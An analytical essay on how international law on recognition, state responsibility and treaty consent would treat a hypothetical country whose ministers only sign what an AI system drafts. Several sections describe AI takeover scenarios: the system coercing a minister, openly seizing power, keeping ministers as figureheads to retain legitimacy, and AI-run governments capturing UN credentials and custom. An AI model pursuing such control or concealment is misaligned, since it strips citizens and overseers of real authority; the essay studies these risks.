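A country run by AI would remain a state. It would have land, people and a working administration, so lawyers would not need the presumption of continuity that protected Somalia. Vidmar (2009), in *Democracy and State Creation in International Law*, disagreed with scholars who thought democracy had become the only legitimate system after the Cold War. He argued that statehood does not depend on a country's type of government and that an existing state need not be a democracy. If other states cannot deny a dictatorship's statehood on the basis of who makes its decisions, they would struggle to justify denying an AI-run country's. Their best reply might be that even a dictatorship is a government of people,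 and that lawyers never wrote down a requirement for human government because they never had to.

The government would also pass the control test, because the population obeys it and it looks likely to last. The test is a way of choosing between claimants, and here only the ministers claim to govern, so the government would pass even if the ministers themselves controlled nothing.

Lawyers sometimes look past formal posts. Muammar Qadhafi apparently renounced his governmental functions in Libya in 1979 but went on commanding the armed forces, and Pavlopoulos thinks this preserved his claim to be the government. In 2011 Qadhafi reportedly said that he had no office to resign from. So a person who gives the orders can count as the government without holding an office, but it does not follow that ministers who only take orders stop counting as the government.

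The capital-city rule, under which states recognize whoever holds the capital, adds little when an AI runs the government, because no rebels threaten the capital. Foreign governments that applied the rule would not notice that anything was wrong.

Title protects the ministers best. Under Pavlopoulos's constitutional rule, they would keep their status without any control as long as they did not resign. The president's resignation would normally end the government's claim, but a single minister's would not. A supporter of Roth's theory, in which title comes from the will of the people, would have more reason to doubt the ministers' title. Voters could still replace the ministers but not the policies, so neither their votes nor their obedience would be good evidence of whether they accepted how the country was run. But Roth admitted that other states seldom act on such doubts.

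Usefulness also favours continued recognition, at least at first. The country pays its debts, answers its letters and keeps its agreements, so a foreign ministry would gain nothing by refusing to deal with it. That could change if the system began to threaten neighbours or cheat its partners. Usefulness is therefore the one test that might count against recognition even if no minister resigned and no rival appeared.

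All five tests favour continued recognition, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Scholars built them from cases in which people competed for power or nobody held it, so all five could be wrong about a government run by AI for the same reason.

### Why Somalia is a poor guide

In the imagined country, government institutions work well and only their director has changed. A diplomat would see none of the signs of collapse that were obvious in Somalia in 1991, when such institutions no longer existed.

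The imagined government would do well on every factor that led Mr Justice Hobhouse to find that Somalia had no government. Only his phrase about the control that a government exercised "of itself" might be a problem. He was writing about a faction with almost no administration, but a later judge could use the phrase to ask whether ministers who cannot refuse a draft have any control of their own.

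Clapham's "letterbox sovereignty", in which whoever opens the letters sent to the palace counts as the ruler, fits a government run by AI surprisingly well. An AI system could open the letters and write the replies while foreigners still saw the president's signature.

The International Court of Justice held Somalia to the memorandum that its weak government had signed with Kenya, and judges would presumably also hold the imagined country to an agreement signed by a minister who controlled little of his own ministry. But that country could not plead, as Somalia could, that it had lacked a fully operational government.

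Foreign governments could also hope to strengthen Somalia's leaders with money and troops. Such aid would not help ministers who had lost control to an AI system inside their own offices, and might only give the system more resources.

### Whether it matters in law who decides

The jurist James Crawford distinguished between formal and actual independence. A state is formally independent if its own authorities legally hold the powers of government. It is actually independent if those authorities also have at least some of what he called "real governmental power". The imagined country is formally independent, but its ministers have hardly any real power.

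Crawford's standard sets out what a territory needs to become a state, so an established state would not lose its status by failing to meet it. Pavlopoulos applies a matching requirement, which he calls autonomy, to governments, but it covers only subordination to a foreign entity. Spiermann (2015), in *General legal characteristics of States*, likewise takes independence in Crawford's work to mean that a state is not controlled by other states, and an AI system that parliament bought and installed is not another state. The nearest precedent is the puppet government, such as the one Vietnam installed in Cambodia in 1979. Most states refused to recognize that government, apparently because it could not have survived without Vietnamese troops.

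Lawyers seem to decide whether domination is "foreign" by the legal relationship, not by how complete the domination is. The Allies took over all the powers of the German government in June 1945, but other states did not regard the Allied authority as subordinate to a foreign power. Crawford thought outside domination might not count as "foreign" there, and Pavlopoulos suggests that Germany's unconditional surrender may have made the difference. By the same reasoning, an AI system that a country had lawfully adopted could be domestic however completely it ruled. The answer would probably change if the system secretly served another state. It is less clear whether it would change if the system served a foreign company, since the examples given of subordination involve states.

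A lawyer seeking to extend the rule could appeal to its purpose. Pavlopoulos writes that the autonomy requirement protects a state's freedom of action, and a country whose ministers cannot refuse a draft has lost much of that freedom. Crawford's method leaves some room for this argument. According to Green (2022), in *The Creation of States as a Cardinal Point*, Crawford accepted that existing rules leave many cases "incompletely determined", although he also thought that some legal arguments were untenable. Green finds a concern for humanity throughout Crawford's reasoning and sums it up as the view that all law is ultimately about people.

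The opposing argument is that a state may choose its own political system. Pavlopoulos warns against readily inferring any rule that would limit this freedom, and the imagined country adopted its system step by step under its own laws. A defender could also cite the *Wimbledon* case. As Spiermann recounts, the Permanent Court of International Justice held in 1923 that a state does not abandon its sovereignty when it binds itself by treaty, because the right to make such commitments is part of sovereignty. Perhaps a country that hands decisions to AI is also using its sovereignty. The comparison fails, however, because nobody in the imagined country can take the decisions back, while a government that has signed a treaty can still renegotiate it, or break it and accept the consequences.

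The same court said in the *Lotus* case of 1927 that the rules binding states come from "their own free will". Spiermann reads this as meaning that no state can make law for another. On his reading, the judges were not concerned with how a state forms its will, so the passage gives little support to the argument that a human being must form it.

### Who answers for what the system does

International law has separate rules for deciding when an act counts as the act of a state. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set them out in its *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). Under Article 4, a state is responsible for the acts of its organs, which include anyone who has that status under its domestic law, such as the president and ministers. If one of them signed an unlawful order without thinking about it, the state would still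 be responsible.

Article 5 covers persons or entities that are not state organs but that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a company that runs a prison for the government. If a statute authorized the AI system to issue fines or send out police patrols, the system would arguably be such an entity, though the agency that operates it would be the more natural candidate. The state would be responsible in either case.

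Article 8 fits less well, because it makes a state responsible for people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control, and in the imagined country the system directs the officials. This would probably not matter, because Articles 4 and 5 already cover almost everything the system does. Under Article 7, the state would also be responsible for organs that exceeded their authority or disobeyed instructions.

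Nuno Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, applied similar reasoning to military AI in 2026. He argues that a state that chooses to deploy AI in cyber operations is responsible for the consequences it could reasonably have foreseen. Victims need not prove intent, which helps them because a complex model's behaviour may not trace back to any human decision. A state that released such a system without proper testing or supervision could not avoid responsibility by saying it had not expected the harm.

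Marques was writing about attacks on computer networks, so extending his argument to a whole government is inference. The extension raises a difficulty because he ties responsibility to a choice. In the imagined country, people chose the original system years ago, but that system may since have chosen its own replacements. A court would probably go back to the original choice, or simply rely on the ministers' signatures.

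These rules determine which state has to pay. They apply whether or not the state's officials made their own decisions, so they cannot be used to tell whether the ministers govern. But they give other countries a practical reason to go on recognizing the government. A neighbour whose power grid the AI system had damaged would want a defendant with money, and would weaken its own claim by announcing that the country had no government.

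### Consent to treaties

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a president, prime minister or foreign minister can normally bind the state without showing special authorization. The state can later challenge a treaty if another negotiating state corrupted its representative (Article 50). A signature obtained by coercing the representative through acts or threats against him has no legal effect (Article 51). The usual example of coercion is Emil Hácha, the president of Czechoslovakia, who signed his country over to German protection in Berlin in March 1939 after Hitler's government threatened to bomb Prague.

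Most of the imagined ministers have suffered neither wrong. They sign because the draft looks sound and they cannot produce another. This dependence is not a ground for setting aside a treaty.

If the system threatened to publish a minister's medical records unless he signed, Article 51 might apply, because it does not specify who must do the coercing. Article 50 would not cover a bribe from the system, because it applies only to corruption by another negotiating state. If another negotiating state had secretly tampered with the system to get a favourable draft, the country might rely on Article 49, which deals with fraud.

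But under Articles 49 and 50, the injured state has to raise the objection, and a state speaks through its government. The AI system writes all of the foreign ministry's letters, and it would have no obvious reason to write one raising this objection. These protections assume that officials can complain once they are free of the pressure, and this country's officials may never be free of it.

Under Taft's reasoning in the Tinoco case, people who later regained control would probably inherit the AI's commitments. But a lender that knew the finance minister had no power to refuse the loan might lose its claim, as the Royal Bank of Canada did over its irregular dealings with Tinoco. That risk would give lenders a reason either to look closely at how the borrower made decisions or to avoid finding out.

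### The comparison with failed states

Some legal writers expect AI to damage the state itself. *Analysis of the Relation between Artificial Intelligence and Failed States* (Mahmoudi and Moradinasab, 2024), by two international lawyers at Shahid Beheshti University in Iran, compares AI with rebel groups. The paper defines a failed state as one that has lost effective control and can no longer meet its obligations to its own people or to other states. Rebels have often caused this, and the paper cites the Taliban and Islamic State as examples. Mahmoudi and Moradinasab argue that AI could do the same because it acts autonomously and beyond the state's control. In their view, AI would not claim to be a state, but it might come to hold de facto control of a territory as the Taliban did.

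The two lawyers say AI can harm human rights, as when a biased program influences a criminal sentence or selects people for welfare investigations. They say it can also harm peace, because governments may be unable to control autonomous weapons. Rebels bring down a few countries at a time, but the lawyers think AI could make every state fail, rich or poor. They compare this to the Covid-19 pandemic, when in their view all states counted as failed because none could protect its people properly.

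Mahmoudi and Moradinasab also expect a split like the one in Jackson's quasi-states, with states keeping control in law as their control in practice fades. They accept that, under the traditional rules, a state does not cease to exist because it fails, but only in circumstances such as merger, break-up or annexation. But they fear that AI could undo the whole system of sovereign states.

The comparison with rebels is accurate in one respect, since both can take decisions away from a government, but their methods differ. Rebels fight the police and set up rival courts, while the imagined system works through the existing police and courts. By the article's definition, the imagined country might not have failed, since it still provides services and keeps its treaties. The pandemic example is also a problem because, if every state failed in 2020, failure had no effect on recognition. Governments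 continued to recognize each other. The article concerns the survival of states and does not discuss whether others would withdraw recognition from a government, so any conclusion about that goes beyond what the two lawyers claim.

Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, describes something closer to the imagined country. He argues that autonomous AI is becoming a power that lawyers cannot classify as legal or illegal, because the systems are not legal persons and sanctions do not influence them. In his account, companies first bring AI into government lawfully, promising efficiency, and the state then loses the ability to govern the systems it depends on. Veitch thinks authoritarian governments are as exposed to this as democracies. He cites a Palantir executive who said in 2021 that the company aimed to become the US government's "central operating system".

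Veitch and Marques may both be right about the imagined country, although they appear to contradict each other. Veitch treats the system's power as wholly outside the law, while Marques denies that AI creates a legal vacuum. Judges could hold the state responsible for every order a minister signed and still have no way to influence the system that wrote the orders. Taxpayers would then pay, and nobody would have a reason to change course. Veitch probably goes too far, at least in this case, because the system needs legal signatures, budgets and contracts to act abroad.

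### How recognition could end

An opposition party might denounce the ministers as figureheads. Foreign governments would find the accusation hard to check, and opposition parties often make similar ones. The party might then win an election on a promise to take back control. Once in office, its leaders would find that they could not overrule the AI system either, and would have to choose between admitting this and approving its decisions. Other states would recognize the new ministers as they had the old ones.

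A neighbouring state with a grievance could accuse a government of being run by AI, for example by declaring a border treaty void because no human had really agreed to it. But it would then have to worry about the same challenge to its own treaties, since most governments will probably use AI to draft documents, and few would want to prove in public that their ministers had read them carefully.

Officials who had lost their posts could form a competing government abroad. This is a more serious threat to recognition, because governments in the past have usually lost recognition to another claimant and rarely through incapacity alone. A whole cabinet that fled before anyone replaced it would have a strong claim, but a minister whom the president had lawfully dismissed would have none. Even ministers who had resigned might try to reclaim their posts, as President Hadi of Yemen successfully did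 in 2015. Pavlopoulos notes that parliament had never given Hadi's resignation the consent that the constitution required. It is unclear whether a resignation under duress counts in international law. In the cases Pavlopoulos found where duress was arguable, including Robert Mugabe's departure in Zimbabwe in 2017, the leader did not try to reclaim the office once the pressure had ended.

Treaty partners might stop trusting the promises of a government run by AI. They can usually guess what ministers want and fear, but they might have no idea what the AI was trying to achieve, and an update could change its aims overnight. This is a good reason to be careful but a weaker reason to withdraw recognition, because partners could instead ask for inspections, take deposits, sign shorter agreements or refuse to sign new ones. Derecognition would also make existing promises harder to enforce.

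A foreign government that thought the AI system was dangerous would have a better reason to withdraw recognition, because doing so could deny the system some of the powers that recognition brings. Foreign governments used recognition this way to keep Libyan and Venezuelan money held abroad from the governments in power, but in both cases they had a rival to recognize. Without a rival, they could freeze the assets and impose sanctions without withdrawing recognition.

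In the calm version of the example, states would probably continue to recognize the government, because each reason to stop either depends on a credible rival or can be addressed in an easier way. This conclusion is least certain if the system frightened several powerful states at once, because they might agree to support a government in exile that they would otherwise have ignored.

### If the system took over openly

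Suppose instead that the system dismissed the ministers, suspended the constitution and announced that it now governed. It could publicly declare itself the government, as the Libyan rebels did in March 2011, but Pavlopoulos assumes that only a person or a group of people can make such a claim. No general rule today gives an AI system a legal status of its own in international law. Talimonchik (2021), in *Prospects for the Recognition of the International Legal Personality of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI can acquire that status only if states grant it, by treaty or by a practice that becomes custom. She thinks the closest existing model is the company, which is also a legal invention.

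The dismissed ministers would still have a constitutional claim to govern. If a few of them reached a foreign capital, other governments could recognize them, and those that feared the AI system would have a strong reason to. States usually recognize whoever controls the capital, but that rule has failed when many states objected to the winner, so controlling the capital would help the system less than it helps most rebels. Foreign governments would probably still deal with the system over trade and prisoners, as several do with the Taliban.

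Germany after 1945 suggests one way the system might do better. Other states accepted the Allied authorities as Germany's government, although they were foreigners with no right to govern under its constitution. Spain even agreed with Britain in 1946 that the Allied authorities could dispose of certain German assets in Spain. So states can accept a very unusual kind of government when a war has left no alternative. But the Allies had won the war, and they were recognized governments made up of people.

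An open takeover would thus risk much of what the system could obtain by leaving the ministers in place. If it cared about foreign assets and treaties, it would do better to keep the ministers, or to have parliament amend the constitution and give it an office lawfully. Albania has already given an AI system a ministerial title. If a constitution made an AI system head of government, other states would have to decide whether their respect for a country's choice of political system covers that choice too.

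### If many governments were hollowed out at once

The discussion so far has assumed that other governments are free to judge for themselves. If AI systems also direct many of those governments, a foreign ministry's decision to recognize the imagined country would reflect the assessment of the system that prepared its files, and several ministries might use systems from the same supplier.

Governments run by AI might protect each other much as African governments protected each other's borders, because any that denounced another's ministers as figureheads would invite scrutiny of its own. They could do this without conspiring, as long as each AI system judged that the precedent would hurt the government it served.

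The UN could not easily correct the mistake of recognizing a government run by AI. Five such governments would be a majority on its nine-member Credentials Committee. If AI systems also ran most of the governments in the General Assembly, its votes would show only that those systems accepted the arrangement. They could even challenge the credentials of a government that people still ran.

If AI systems were already directing most governments, they could also change the law. States create customary rules by following practices they accept as binding, and ministers' signatures would count as usual. The AI systems could therefore, in effect, grant themselves the legal status that, according to Talimonchik, only states can give.

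On the constitutive view, recognition makes a state, and every country would still be recognized, so it would be hard to say that anything had gone wrong. Supporters of the declaratory view could object that the facts about who governs do not depend on other states' opinions. But they would need someone independent to establish those facts, and they could no longer assume that a foreign government was independent.

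### Evidence that would decide between the answers

Other states might go on recognizing a government run by AI because they did not know AI was running it, or because they knew and did not mind. Observers could not tell these apart until somebody published proof. The most informative case would therefore be proof that AI was running a real government that had no rival waiting to replace it. If embassies carried on as before, this would support the view that recognition does not depend on who makes a government's decisions. If several states withdrew recognition even without a rival to recognize instead, it would be a clear case of a government losing recognition through incapacity alone.

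Comparing two governments that had been exposed as run by AI would be better still. If other states kept recognizing one but abandoned the other, whose former ministers had formed a cabinet abroad, the rival cabinet would look like the decisive factor. The two governments would have to be similar in other ways, since states would probably treat a large nuclear power more gently than a small debtor.

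Historians could already study past rulers who were too ill, too young or too isolated to govern while courtiers used their signatures, and examine what foreign envoys knew and reported home. If envoys regularly knew and their governments did nothing, indifference would explain continued recognition better than ignorance would. The comparison with AI would still be imperfect, because courtiers are people whom ambassadors can meet and bribe, and who eventually die.

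Smaller signs may appear earlier in treaties and loan contracts. Negotiators might require that a named official be able to refuse in practice, or lenders might charge more when a finance ministry could not show how often it had rejected the AI's advice. A court might hear a claim that a minister had consented only in form. To guard against many governments keeping only formal control, researchers could check whether countries with the same AI supplier react in the same way to a disclosure about one of its customers.
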